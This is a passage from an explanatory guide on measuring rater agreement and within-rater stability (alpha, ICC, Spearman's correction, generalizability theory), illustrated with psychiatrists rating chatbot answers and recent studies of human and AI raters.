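Do is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item. De is the average disagreement between ratings across the whole data set, whichever items they belong to. Researchers choose a measure of disagreement, which depends on the type of rating. For unordered categories, disagreement is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numbers, it is the squared difference. For ordinal scales, it depends on how many ratings lie between two points, so researchers don't have to assume that the steps are equal.

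Suppose one psychiatrist rates four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The squared difference is 1 for every answer, so Do is 1. The average squared difference over all possible pairs of the eight ratings is 3.43, so alpha is 1 − 1/3.43 = 0.71. If the company treated the five scores as unordered categories, alpha would be −0.12, because the psychiatrists never gave the same answer the same score. The gap between the two alphas is usually smaller. In Krippendorff's example with four raters and 12 items, alpha is 0.74 for unordered categories, 0.82 for an ordinal scale and 0.85 for numbers.

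Seven of the 48 possible ratings in that example are missing. Alpha uses whatever pairs of ratings each item has and drops items with only one rating. Gaps like these are common when busy experts do the rating. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), 15 counselling experts shared the rating of 18 simulated sessions, and each session received eight to ten ratings. But alpha can't correct for gaps that aren't random. If psychiatrists skip the answers they find hardest, the remaining ratings will show too much agreement.

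For an ordinal scale such as the company's, weighted kappa suits two people who rate everything, and alpha is better for larger panels or incomplete ratings. Fleiss' kappa is enough when a panel sorts every item into unordered categories. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) matches coefficients to data in much the same way, but wrongly equates alpha with Cohen's kappa for two raters. With two raters, alpha is nearly the same as Scott's pi.

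### Ranking alike and scoring alike

The psychiatrists who gave 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 3, 4 have an exact agreement of 0, but they differ only in *severity*, because one always scores the answers a point lower than the other. Their ratings therefore have perfect *consistency*, which only requires the items to be ordered and spaced alike, but poor *absolute agreement*, which requires identical ratings.

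The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, can measure either. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items, like the 27% for the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, break each rating down into parts:

rating = overall average + effect of the item + severity of the rater + remainder

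The remainder includes both a rater's unusual reaction to a particular item and random error, which researchers can't separate unless raters repeat their ratings. The two kinds of ICC differ in whether severity counts as error:

consistency = item variance / (item variance + remainder variance)

absolute agreement = item variance / (item variance + severity variance + remainder variance)

In the example, the four answers average 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and the two psychiatrists average 3.5 and 2.5. When statisticians estimate a variance from a sample, they divide by one less than the number of values. This gives a variance of 1.67 for the answers and 0.5 for the psychiatrists' severity, with no variance left over. Consistency is therefore 1.67 / 1.67 = 1.0, and absolute agreement is 1.67 / 2.17 = 0.77.

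Shrout and Fleiss describe three designs for a study of raters. Each design has one intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rating and another for the average of several, which makes six forms. In a name such as ICC(2,1), the first number is the design and the second is how many ratings go into each score. In their example, four judges rate six items, so the ICC for the average of all four ratings under the second design is ICC(2,4).

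| Design | What the ICC counts as error | Single rating | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: different raters for each item | Severity and remainder, which cannot be separated | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 2: the same raters for every item, standing for a larger pool of raters | Severity and remainder | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| 3: the same raters for every item, and no others matter | Remainder only | 0.71 | 0.91 |

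All six figures come from the same 24 ratings, so readers need to know an ICC's form to interpret it. Popular software uses McGraw and Wong's later list of ten forms, and *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* matches these to the original six.

Confusing single ratings with averages can reverse a comparison. In *AVI-Personality*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked 17 recruiters and four personality experts to assess possible interview questions. They report the reliability of each group's average rating, with an ICC(2,17) of 0.88 for the recruiters and an ICC(2,4) of 0.66 for the experts. The recruiters' figure is higher because their average includes more people. For a single rater, reliability works out at about 0.30 for the recruiters and 0.33 for the experts.

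A constant difference in severity doesn't matter if both psychiatrists rate every answer and the company only wants to know which answers are safest. It does matter if the company divides the answers between them, because an answer's score then depends partly on who read it. It also matters if there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 4, one psychiatrist would approve two of the four answers and the other only one.

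The statistician John Bartko argued that consistency is never an adequate standard for raters, but Shrout and Fleiss disagreed. If the same judges rate every item and a researcher correlates their average ratings with something else, such as how patients fared, the judges' severity cannot affect the correlation, so the ICC for consistency is the right one.

AI systems can be much more lenient than human raters. Kiuchi and colleagues had four AI systems score the same 18 sessions as their experts. On a five-point scale for overall quality, the systems' average scores were 1.17 to 1.93 points higher than the experts'. A developer who used one of these systems with the experts' pass mark would approve many sessions that the experts would fail. Subtracting a constant from the scores would not fully correct this, because the gap also depended on which version of the AI counsellor produced the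 session.

Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating all three single-rating ICCs. The raters don't differ much in severity if the three values are nearly equal, but they do if consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, as it is for the two psychiatrists.

### A narrow range of items

Every coefficient so far compares the raters' disagreements with the variation in the ratings, so when the items are much alike, even small disagreements are relatively large. Suppose the two psychiatrists had rated only the middle two answers, one giving them 3 and 4 and the other 2 and 3. They would still be one point apart on each answer, but the item variance would fall from 1.67 to 0.5, and absolute agreement would fall from 0.77 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50.

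In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026), medical students practised counselling an actor who played a parent hesitant about an infant's vaccinations. Four communication experts rated the conversations on a five-point scale. To check agreement, more than one expert rated each of six conversations, which gave 31 pairs of ratings. The ratings were identical in 42% of the pairs and within one point in 94%, but alpha was only 0.24.

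Hallmen and André attribute the low alpha to the narrow range of the six conversations. A rough calculation with squared differences supports this. If the ratings had varied as much as they did across all 195 conversations in the study, disagreements of the same size would have given an alpha of about 0.6. Pairs of these experts had also rated other sets of conversations, with ICCs between 0.77 and 0.85. In another part of the study, four school counselling experts rated 24 conversations between trainee teachers and parents. Their ratings were identical in 47% of pairs and within one point in 97%. This is hardly better than the agreement on the six conversations, but the alpha was 0.52. The comparison is loose because the two groups answered different questions.

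The low figure still means that the experts' ratings of those six conversations are a poor guide to which was best. It does not show that the experts would fail to tell a good conversation from a terrible one, since the set may not have included either. Agreement within one point is no better as a measure of skill, because when most ratings are 3 or 4, raters will be within one point of each other almost regardless of skill.

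The company could raise its coefficient by adding a few dangerous answers that any psychiatrist would rate 1. But the higher coefficient would exaggerate how well the psychiatrists can rank ordinary answers. The answers in an agreement study should vary about as much as the answers the company will compare using the ratings.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often describe a coefficient with a word such as "substantial". The best-known labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch: below 0 is poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They offered these as benchmarks for discussing one example, the two neurologists, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". By these labels, the same diagnoses show fair agreement with linear weights and moderate agreement with quadratic weights.

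Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. Researchers usually treat ratings with an alpha above 0.80 as reliable and those with an alpha between 0.67 and 0.80 as good enough for tentative conclusions. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff proposed these cut-offs for content analysis in 1980, with many reservations about the lower one, and they became the norm in language processing research after Jean Carletta recommended them in 1996. By 2004 Krippendorff was calling even 0.80 "a pretty low standard".

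Many psychologists interpret ICCs using guidelines that Domenic Cicchetti published in 1994: below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* uses these bands but mistakenly credits them to Koo and Li. *Scoring reading parameters* credits Koo and Li with a different set: poor below 0.5, moderate up to 0.75, good up to 0.9, and excellent above that. An ICC of 0.70 is therefore good by Cicchetti's bands but moderate by the other set.

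No cut-off could suit every study, because the coefficients depend on the range of items, the number of categories and the weight given to each kind of disagreement, as well as on the raters. The right cut-off also depends on how the ratings will be used. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". They describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which agreement did not reliably predict how well a machine-learning system would learn from the ratings. Random disagreements did little harm, but disagreements with a pattern could distort what the system learned even when agreement was high.

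The company would do better to work out how a disagreement would affect its use of the ratings. In the mostly safe batch, for example, each psychiatrist's list of ten unsafe answers includes five that the other considers safe. That may be acceptable if somebody checks every answer on the list, but not if the company retrains its chatbot on one psychiatrist's marks.

A high coefficient also means little if the raters conferred. Krippendorff recommends at least three raters, chosen by stated criteria, who work independently and follow written instructions fixed in advance. Even when long-standing colleagues rate separately, they may agree because of shared knowledge that is not in the instructions. In that case, a new panel could not reproduce their ratings.

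### How uncertain is the coefficient?

The company would have got a different coefficient with other answers or other psychiatrists, so it needs a *confidence interval*, a range of values that are plausible given the data. Testing whether agreement beats chance is less helpful, because any raters who read the answers should manage that. The 95% interval for kappa is about 0.68 to 0.92 in the mixed batch and 0.16 to 0.73 in the mostly safe one, allowing only for chance in which answers the company sampled. The second interval runs from slight to substantial agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. It is so wide because it depends heavily on the few answers that anybody marked unsafe.

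These intervals assume that only these two psychiatrists will ever do the rating. To learn how well psychiatrists in general agree, the company also has to allow for chance in the choice of raters. Shrout and Fleiss give an interval formula for ICC(2,1) that does this. In their example with four judges and six items, the ICC is 0.29 and the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.76.

For other coefficients, researchers can use a *bootstrap*, which imitates repeating the study. A computer draws 100 answers at random from the original 100, so that some can appear more than once and others not at all, and then draws a panel from the original raters in the same way. It calculates the coefficient for the new data and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If a rater appears twice in a panel, the calculation should not compare that rater with their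 own copy, because the two always agree.

Many published intervals come from resampling only the items, which makes them too narrow for claims about other raters. But resampling raters works poorly with tiny panels. Three psychiatrists can form only ten different panels of three, and three of those panels consist of the same person repeated, so there are no two raters to compare. A company with three psychiatrists can publish the coefficient for each pair, but it needs a larger panel to estimate how well psychiatrists in general would agree.

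## Does the same rater give the same rating twice?

Psychiatrists may show low agreement because each applies a steady personal standard or because their ratings are noisy. The company can find out which only by having each psychiatrist rate some of the same answers again. *Within-rater stability* is how closely the new ratings match the old ones.

The company can measure stability with any coefficient from the previous section by treating a psychiatrist's first and second ratings as coming from two people. It should use the same coefficient for stability and for agreement between raters, since a self-agreement of 80% and a kappa of 0.50 between raters are on different scales. It also has to decide whether a change in how severely a psychiatrist rates counts as instability. If so, it should measure absolute agreement rather than consistency.

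### Planning the repeats

The company should choose the answers to repeat at random, or by a feature of the text such as its length, but not by their first ratings. When psychiatrists disagree sharply about an answer, one of them has often made a mistake, perhaps by misreading a sentence. People seldom make the same mistake twice, so ratings of these answers change more than usual, and choosing them would make the psychiatrists look less stable than they are.

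A handful of repeats is too few to judge an individual rater. If a psychiatrist's two sets of ratings correlate at 0.70, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 0.87 with 20 repeated answers and from −0.48 to 0.98 with five. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a benchmark for speech translation in Nigerian languages, scattered five randomly chosen repeats through each survey. Five repeats may expose a very careless rater, but they are too few to measure how consistent a careful rater is.

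Raters should not recognise repeated items. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate the similarity of pairs of chatbot responses on a five-point scale. Each person saw three of the pairs again, after at least 12 other items and with the two responses in reverse order. Reversing the order matters even more when people choose which of two responses they prefer. Someone who always picks the one on the left will look perfectly stable if the order stays the same, but will contradict every earlier choice if the researchers reverse it.

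The eight people gave 72 repeated ratings across overall similarity, meaning and form. Of these, 53 matched the original rating exactly, and none differed by more than one point. Two different people were within one point of each other in only 78% to 84% of comparisons. Memory may have helped, because each person took about an hour to do all the ratings, so the repeats probably came only minutes after the originals.

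Qiu and colleagues also included *catch items*, which have an obvious right answer. Each was a pair of identical responses, and people gave the top score in 46 of 48 cases. If a psychiatrist's ratings change a lot and they also fail the catch items, they probably weren't paying attention. If they pass, the answers may be hard to rate or the rubric may be vague.

### How long to wait

If the two ratings are close together, raters may remember their earlier ratings and repeat them, which inflates the estimate of stability. Raters may also change their minds for good reasons over a longer gap, and the calculation will count that change as error.

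In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored translations into Japanese from 0 to 100. Each document's translations included some duplicates. A translator's two scores for a duplicate differed by 5.5 to 14.1 points on average, depending on the set-up, while the scores of two different translators differed by 13.4 to 20.0 points. The first range is probably too low, because the translators saw the duplicates while working on the same document and could return to earlier screens to change their scores.

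*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) identifies 56 papers on language processing that report within-rater stability, more than half of them about machine translation. Many of the other papers in the archive it searched had no need to report it. Fifteen of the 56 don't give enough detail to work out the time between the two ratings, and most of the rest repeated items within the same session. In the two papers that compared different gaps, raters became less consistent as the gap grew, from a few minutes to a few days in one and from a week to a month in the other.

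The decline may level off. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), German speakers who were fluent in English labelled 96 texts as hateful or not, then labelled them again two to eight weeks later. The 22 people who passed every attention check repeated 74.5% of their labels, a kappa of 0.49, and those who waited longer were no less consistent. But few people had the longer gaps, so this is only weak evidence that two weeks is long enough to wait.

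The second time, raters saw half of the texts in the other language, and their ratings were slightly more stable on those (76.9%) than on the texts repeated in the same language (72.3%). If they had been relying on their memory of the wording, their ratings should have been more stable when the wording was the same.

Longer projects give raters time to learn. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, spent two weeks on about 175 others, and then labelled the first 30 again from scratch. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.44 between a person's first and second labels and was 0.32 between different people in the first round.

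Some of the changes look like improvements, as people often replaced a broad label such as "liking" with a more specific one. An AI model that learned from 30 of the later examples predicted the labels of the other dialogues slightly better than one that learned from the earlier examples, scoring 0.536 against 0.521 out of 1. But the same people had labelled those other dialogues in between, so they may have settled into a habit. The organisers had also held a session to answer questions after the first round. A stability coefficient doesn't show whether a change came from learning, habit or error. The company can at least avoid changing the rubric or retraining its psychiatrists between the two rounds.

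### The ceiling on agreement

Raters who can't reproduce their own ratings can't agree closely with anyone else's either. A simple model shows how closely they can agree:

rating = the rater's settled view of the item + occasion error

A psychiatrist's settled view is the average rating they would give the answer over many occasions. *Occasion error* is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. The classical model assumes that these errors are independent of the settled views, of the same psychiatrist's errors on other occasions, and of anybody else's errors.

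A correlation is the *covariance* of two lists (the average product of their distances from their means) divided by the product of their standard deviations, which are the square roots of their variances. A psychiatrist's two sets of ratings have only the settled views in common, so their covariance is the variance of those views. If the ratings are equally spread out on both occasions, this gives:

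stability = variance of settled views / variance of ratings

The ratings of two different psychiatrists can covary only through their settled views. Their covariance is the correlation between those views, multiplied by the standard deviation of each psychiatrist's views. To get the correlation between their ratings, we divide by the standard deviations of the ratings. For each psychiatrist, the standard deviation of views over that of ratings is the square root of stability, so:

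correlation between raters = correlation between settled views × √(stability of A × stability of B)

No correlation can exceed 1, so two psychiatrists' ratings cannot correlate more highly than the square root of the product of their stabilities. With stabilities of 0.81 and 0.64, the ceiling is √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72, even if their settled views are identical. If their ratings correlate at 0.54, the correlation between their settled views is 0.54 / 0.72 = 0.75. This correction goes back to a 1904 paper by the psychologist Charles Spearman. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, has a similar proof that independent errors make an observed correlation smaller than the true one. Rating more answers would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't raise the ceiling.

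The formula also gives a ceiling on how well an AI system can appear to predict human ratings. For a perfect predictor, which has no error and therefore a stability of 1, the ceiling is the square root of the stability of the human ratings. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates this ceiling for data sets of ratings, so that developers can tell a weak model from noisy data. For a model that also has errors, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the square root of the product of the human and model reliabilities, assuming that people and the model measure the same underlying score.

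Researchers often estimate reliability for these formulas by splitting the raters into two groups and correlating the groups' averages. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of AI judges, reports a reliability of only 0.093 for workers' average ratings by occupation, which gives a ceiling of about 0.30. According to the paper, this figure depends on the assumptions and cannot replace repeated ratings of the same response. Splitting the raters counts differences between people as error, even when each person would give the same rating every time.

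A badly chosen gap between ratings also distorts the correction. Suppose two psychiatrists' ratings correlate at 0.40 and each has a true stability of 0.50. Their settled views then correlate at 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, so they largely share a standard. If the company repeats the answers after ten minutes and memory raises the measured stability to 0.80, the calculation gives 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50. The psychiatrists then seem to have quite different standards, when they are mostly inconsistent. A gap long enough for views to change makes the measured stability too low, so lasting differences between the psychiatrists look like noise.

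The correlation between two raters can exceed the ceiling when their errors are not independent. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three people scored 1,000 texts for subjectivity, from 0 to 100. Four months later, two of them scored 250 of the texts again. One rater's new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.58 and the other's at 0.42, which puts the ceiling at 0.49. But the two raters' new scores correlated with each other at 0.68.

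The choice of texts probably explains this. The researchers had picked 220 of the 250 because one person's first score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. The first scores of those texts therefore contained unusually large errors, which lowered the self-correlations. The second scores didn't have this problem, and their correlation of 0.68 is close to the 0.63 between the same two people on all 1,000 texts. The two may also have changed their minds in the same direction, which would also raise their correlation above the ceiling.

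### How stable are people in practice?

Abercrombie and colleagues followed their review with an experiment on four common labelling tasks. Of the 30 crowdworkers they recruited, 16 labelled 50 items in each task and labelled the same items again two weeks later.

| Task | Possible labels | Agreement with own earlier label | Agreement with other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
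| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four tasks | | 74.2% | 66.7% |

People disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time and with their own earlier labels 25.8% of the time. Inconsistency within each person could therefore account for most of the disagreement between people, although working out how much comes from lasting personal differences requires more analysis. Even the most stable person repeated only 81.5% of their labels, and the least stable repeated 67.5%, so a few careless workers do not explain the instability.

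The researchers chose items on which earlier labellers had disagreed, which are probably harder than most, so these figures don't show how stable people are on ordinary items. Unlike in the Estonian study, the selection was based on other people's labels, so it did not favour errors in either of the crowdworkers' two rounds. But nearly half of the recruits did not finish, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

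The gap between self-agreement and agreement with others was largest in the logical task, where people decided whether one sentence follows from another. This didn't support the researchers' expectation that judgements about offence and sentiment would be more subjective than judgements about grammar and logic, with larger lasting differences between people. Comparing the tasks by percentage agreement is also risky, because the two tasks with the highest agreement were the ones with only two labels, where chance agreement tends to be higher.

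Abercrombie and colleagues propose a matrix for interpreting the two measures together, for a whole data set or a single item:

| | Low agreement between raters | High agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| **High stability within raters** | Subjective: people hold different but steady views | Straightforward, with good-quality labels |
| **Low stability within raters** | Ambiguous or difficult, or poor-quality labels | Systematic errors, or a change in everyone's values |

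Because of the ceiling, high agreement with low stability should be rare. Raters who give inconsistent ratings can agree with each other only if something shifts all their ratings together, such as a news event between the two rounds. In the experiment, 9% of the items still had high agreement and low stability, which may just reflect the small number of raters.

The researchers tried to validate the matrix and failed. Two postdoctoral researchers labelled each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, settling their disagreements by discussion with a third. If the matrix works, then, for example, the items they called ambiguous should have had low stability. But agreement and stability differed little between the three groups of items (p = 0.26, meaning chance alone would produce differences at least this large about a quarter of the time).

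This result doesn't refute the matrix, because the labels used to test it were so unreliable that they could hardly have matched any theory. Before their discussions, the two researchers agreed with a kappa of 0.47 on the logical task but only 0.26 on offence, 0.11 on sentiment and 0.02 on referring expressions. Still, a position in the matrix doesn't prove why people disagreed. "Ambiguous" and "poor-quality" share a cell, so the company would need catch items to tell whether the answer was confusing or the psychiatrist was careless.

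Preferences between chatbot responses can be unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses to their own questions, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called one response "much" better and fell to 59% when they had called it "slightly" better. The researchers used only the strong preferences to test their model, which is sensible if weak preferences are mostly noise. With so few comparisons, though, the difference between 74% and 59% could be chance.

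### What changes between occasions

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran cite *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, for evidence that people's judgements vary with their mood, the time of day, the weather and how well their sports team is doing. Researchers often measure within-rater stability in physiotherapy and speech pathology, and have also measured it in software engineering and economics.

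Earlier items can also influence a rating. One rater of the Estonian texts told Gailit and colleagues that after several subjective texts in a row, they felt they had begun to look for signs of objectivity and scored the next texts lower. Other researchers have found order effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech. A psychiatrist who has just read three dangerous answers may likewise rate a mediocre one generously.

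A bad mood that lowers every score in a session by one point reduces absolute agreement but not correlation. Rating one answer generously because it follows three dangerous ones changes only that score, so it reduces both. If the company shows the answers in the same order in both rounds, the same error may occur twice and be mistaken for stability. If all the psychiatrists see the same order, they may share the error, which would inflate their agreement. The company can avoid both problems by shuffling the answers separately for each psychiatrist and each round.

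Stability can also vary between parts of the same task. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where the segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The expert had designed the scheme, so unfamiliarity can't be the reason. However, the scheme named the functions without defining them, which left a lot to interpretation. One person's results may not generalise, but the company should still measure stability separately for each of its scales. For example, a psychiatrist might be consistent when rating whether an answer mentions a helpline but not when rating whether it is warm.

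### Can the company avoid repeats?

Asking raters to repeat their ratings costs money, and experts may resent it. But checking only whether the averages are stable isn't enough, because averages can be steady when individuals are not. Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, compared repeated collections of ratings. In one set of tasks, 15 people at a time judged which concepts were relevant to a news video, and the organisers ran each task three times, at least three months apart. Alpha between raters was only 0.25 to 0.44, yet the share of people who chose each concept correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 between runs. These results are reassuring for anyone who uses the averages, but we can't tell from them whether any one person would repeat their choices.

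A rater who compares items instead of scoring them can make contradictory choices within a single session. Suppose a psychiatrist judges answer A safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. These choices are *intransitive*, because no ranking of the three answers fits them all. In *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, Amidei (2020) proposes using such contradictions to measure a rater's consistency without showing any pair twice.

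The method needs a correction for chance like the one in kappa. With ties allowed, there are 27 possible sets of choices among three answers, and 13 of them are transitive, so random choices would be transitive 48% of the time. If a psychiatrist's choices are transitive in 90% of triples, the corrected figure is (0.90 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.81. Without ties, six of the eight possible sets are transitive, so random choices would be transitive 75% of the time and the same psychiatrist would score only 0.60. Amidei considers the measure unsuitable for choices without ties for this reason.

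The proposal has not been tested on real raters. It does not apply to scores on a scale, and it works poorly when the criterion is broad. A psychiatrist could prefer A to B for its warmth and C to A for its accuracy, so intransitive choices need not mean carelessness. Checking transitivity also cannot detect a change of standard between sessions, because a psychiatrist who ranks the answers one way on Monday and the opposite way on Friday is transitive on both days.

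## How much of a rating is shared and how much is the rater's own?

Suppose the company pays each psychiatrist to rate some of the answers again on a second occasion. It can then combine the psychiatrists' agreement with each other and their agreement with themselves to estimate how much of their judgement is shared. The standard method is *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and several colleagues set out in 1972. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, explains the name. The company wants to generalize from the scores three particular psychiatrists gave on one afternoon to all the psychiatrists and days it might have used, and each source of variation in the ratings can make that generalization wrong.

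### The parts of a rating

The theory treats a rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + item + severity + private component + occasion error

The item part is how far above or below the average answer psychiatrists in general would rate this answer. The *private component* is one psychiatrist's lasting reaction to this particular answer.

Suppose psychiatrists would give a certain answer 3.9 on average. One psychiatrist usually rates 0.4 lower than the rest, so we would expect a 3.5 from them, but they give it a 5. The extra 1.5 might be a lasting opinion (a private component), perhaps because they think the answer handles a question about medication unusually well, or it might be a slip (an occasion error). To find out, the company has to ask the same psychiatrist again, because other psychiatrists would bring private components and occasion errors of their own. If the psychiatrist gives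 the answer a 4 the second time, their two ratings are 1.5 and 0.5 above what we expected. A simple estimate of their lasting opinion is the average of these, 1.0, which leaves 0.5 of the original 1.5 as chance.

Two ratings of one answer are a poor basis for an estimate. But the company only needs to know how large each part tends to be, and it can learn that from many answers. Suppose the variances are as follows:

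| Part of the rating | Variance | Which ratings have it in common |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.40 | All ratings of the same answer |
| Severity | 0.15 | All ratings by the same psychiatrist |
| Private component | 0.30 | Ratings of the same answer by the same psychiatrist |
| Occasion error | 0.15 | None |
| Total | 1.00 | |

The company can calculate these from the ratings it observes. Two psychiatrists' ratings of the same answers share only the item part, so their covariance is 0.40. One psychiatrist's first and second ratings share both the item part and the private component, so their covariance is 0.70. The variance of one psychiatrist's ratings on a single occasion is 0.85, which includes everything except severity because that is the same for every answer. Subtraction gives 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 for the private component and 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15 for occasion error. The company can estimate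 severity from the differences between the psychiatrists' average ratings, but only roughly with a panel of three.

If nobody rates anything twice, the company has the 0.40 and the 0.85 but not the 0.70. It knows that the private component and occasion error add up to 0.45, but it can't tell how large each one is.

The four variances give all the coefficients from the previous sections, along with a new one:

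- The ICC for absolute agreement between single ratings is 0.40 / 1.00 = 0.40.
- The ICC for consistency ignores severity, so it is 0.40 / 0.85 = 0.47.
- A psychiatrist's consistency with their own earlier ratings is 0.70 / 0.85 = 0.82.
- The shared part of a psychiatrist's stable judgement about the answers is 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57.

Spearman's correction for instability, which divides 0.47 by 0.82, also gives 0.57. This means that 57% of the stable part of a psychiatrist's view of the answers is common to psychiatrists in general, and the other 43% is the individual's own.

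Without the repeat ratings, the company would know only that the psychiatrists share between 47% and 100% of their stable judgement. The figure would be 47% if the whole 0.45 were private judgement, and 100% if it were all occasion error.

### What averaging does

The company averages its psychiatrists' ratings, and an average is more reliable than a single rating. When several psychiatrists rate an answer, the item part is the same for all of them and survives the averaging. Their severities, private components and occasion errors differ and partly cancel out. With *k* psychiatrists, the variance of these three parts shrinks from 0.60 to 0.60 / *k*:

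reliability of the average = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 / *k*)

With three psychiatrists this is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67, and with ten it is 0.40 / 0.46 = 0.87. The same calculation works from the reliability of a single rating, *r*, without the separate variances. In that form it is the *Spearman-Brown formula*, which Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

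| Psychiatrists averaged | Reliability of the average | Private share of each psychiatrist's stable judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 43% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 43% |
| 6 | 0.80 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 43% |
| 30 | 0.95 | 43% |

These figures count differences in severity between raters as error. If the same panel rates every answer and the company only wants to rank the answers, it can use the consistency of 0.47 instead, which rises to 0.73 with three psychiatrists and 0.90 with ten.

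The last column stays the same because adding psychiatrists to a panel doesn't change any individual's opinion. A reliability of 0.87 means that another ten psychiatrists would produce much the same averages. The company can rely on those averages as a summary of what psychiatrists think, but not as evidence that they agree with one another.

The formula also gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability, *R*:

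*k* = *R* × (1 − *r*) / (*r* × (1 − *R*))

To reach a reliability of 0.80, the company needs to average ratings from 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.40 × 0.20) = 6 psychiatrists. To reach 0.90, it needs 14. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, differences between answers made up about 27% of the variance in a single psychiatrist's ratings. An average of three psychiatrists therefore has a reliability of about 0.53, and reaching 0.80 would take about 11. On the scale for whether the chatbot was clear about its own limits, differences between answers made up only about 9% of the variance, so reaching 0.80 would take about 40 psychiatrists.

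Training doesn't necessarily remove the need for large panels. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2024) analysed ratings of American mathematics lessons by 63 people who had a background in mathematics, had passed a certification exam and attended calibration meetings every two weeks. Their ratings still correlated at only 0.19 to 0.47, depending on which of 13 aspects of teaching they were judging. If we treat these correlations as reliabilities, an average would need about five raters to reach 0.80 on the aspect with the best agreement and about 17 on the one with the worst.

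Having the same psychiatrist rate an answer several times improves reliability less than adding psychiatrists, because repeats only average out occasion error. Three ratings from one psychiatrist give a reliability of 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.05) = 0.44, compared with 0.67 for one rating from each of three psychiatrists. Practitioners of generalizability theory call this kind of planning a *decision study*. The company needs some repeats to estimate the size of the private component, but after that it should spend its money on more psychiatrists.

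### Which reliability to report

Many researchers use the average of several ratings but report only the reliability of a single rating. Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue in *k-Rater Reliability* that this understates how reliable the data are. Their example is WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that researchers use to test whether software can judge similarity of meaning. Thirteen people rated every pair, and researchers use only the averages. The reliability of a single rating is 0.59, while that of the average of 13 is 0.95.

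Wong and Paritosh checked this kind of calculation by collecting the ratings again in two new rounds, each with 13 ratings per pair. Between the two rounds, alpha was 0.57 for single ratings and 0.94 for the averages. The Spearman-Brown formula needed only two ratings per pair to predict the reliability of averages of more ratings well.

They define *k-rater reliability* as the agreement, corrected for chance, between two such repetitions of a combined rating. This definition also covers majority votes, for which they know of no formula like Spearman-Brown. With enough ratings per item, researchers can simulate the repetitions by bootstrapping. For WordSim-353, this gave almost the same result as the Spearman-Brown formula.

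Wong and Paritosh expect some readers to be uneasy about the *k*-rater figure, because anyone can raise it by buying more ratings instead of writing better guidelines. They recommend publishing it with the single-rater figure, since the single-rater figure describes the rating process and the *k*-rater figure describes the data people use. That is good advice, but neither figure separates a rater's private judgement from error that varies between occasions. A company that wants to know whether its psychiatrists share a standard therefore also has to measure and publish how consistently each psychiatrist rates the same items on different occasions.

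### Private taste in faces

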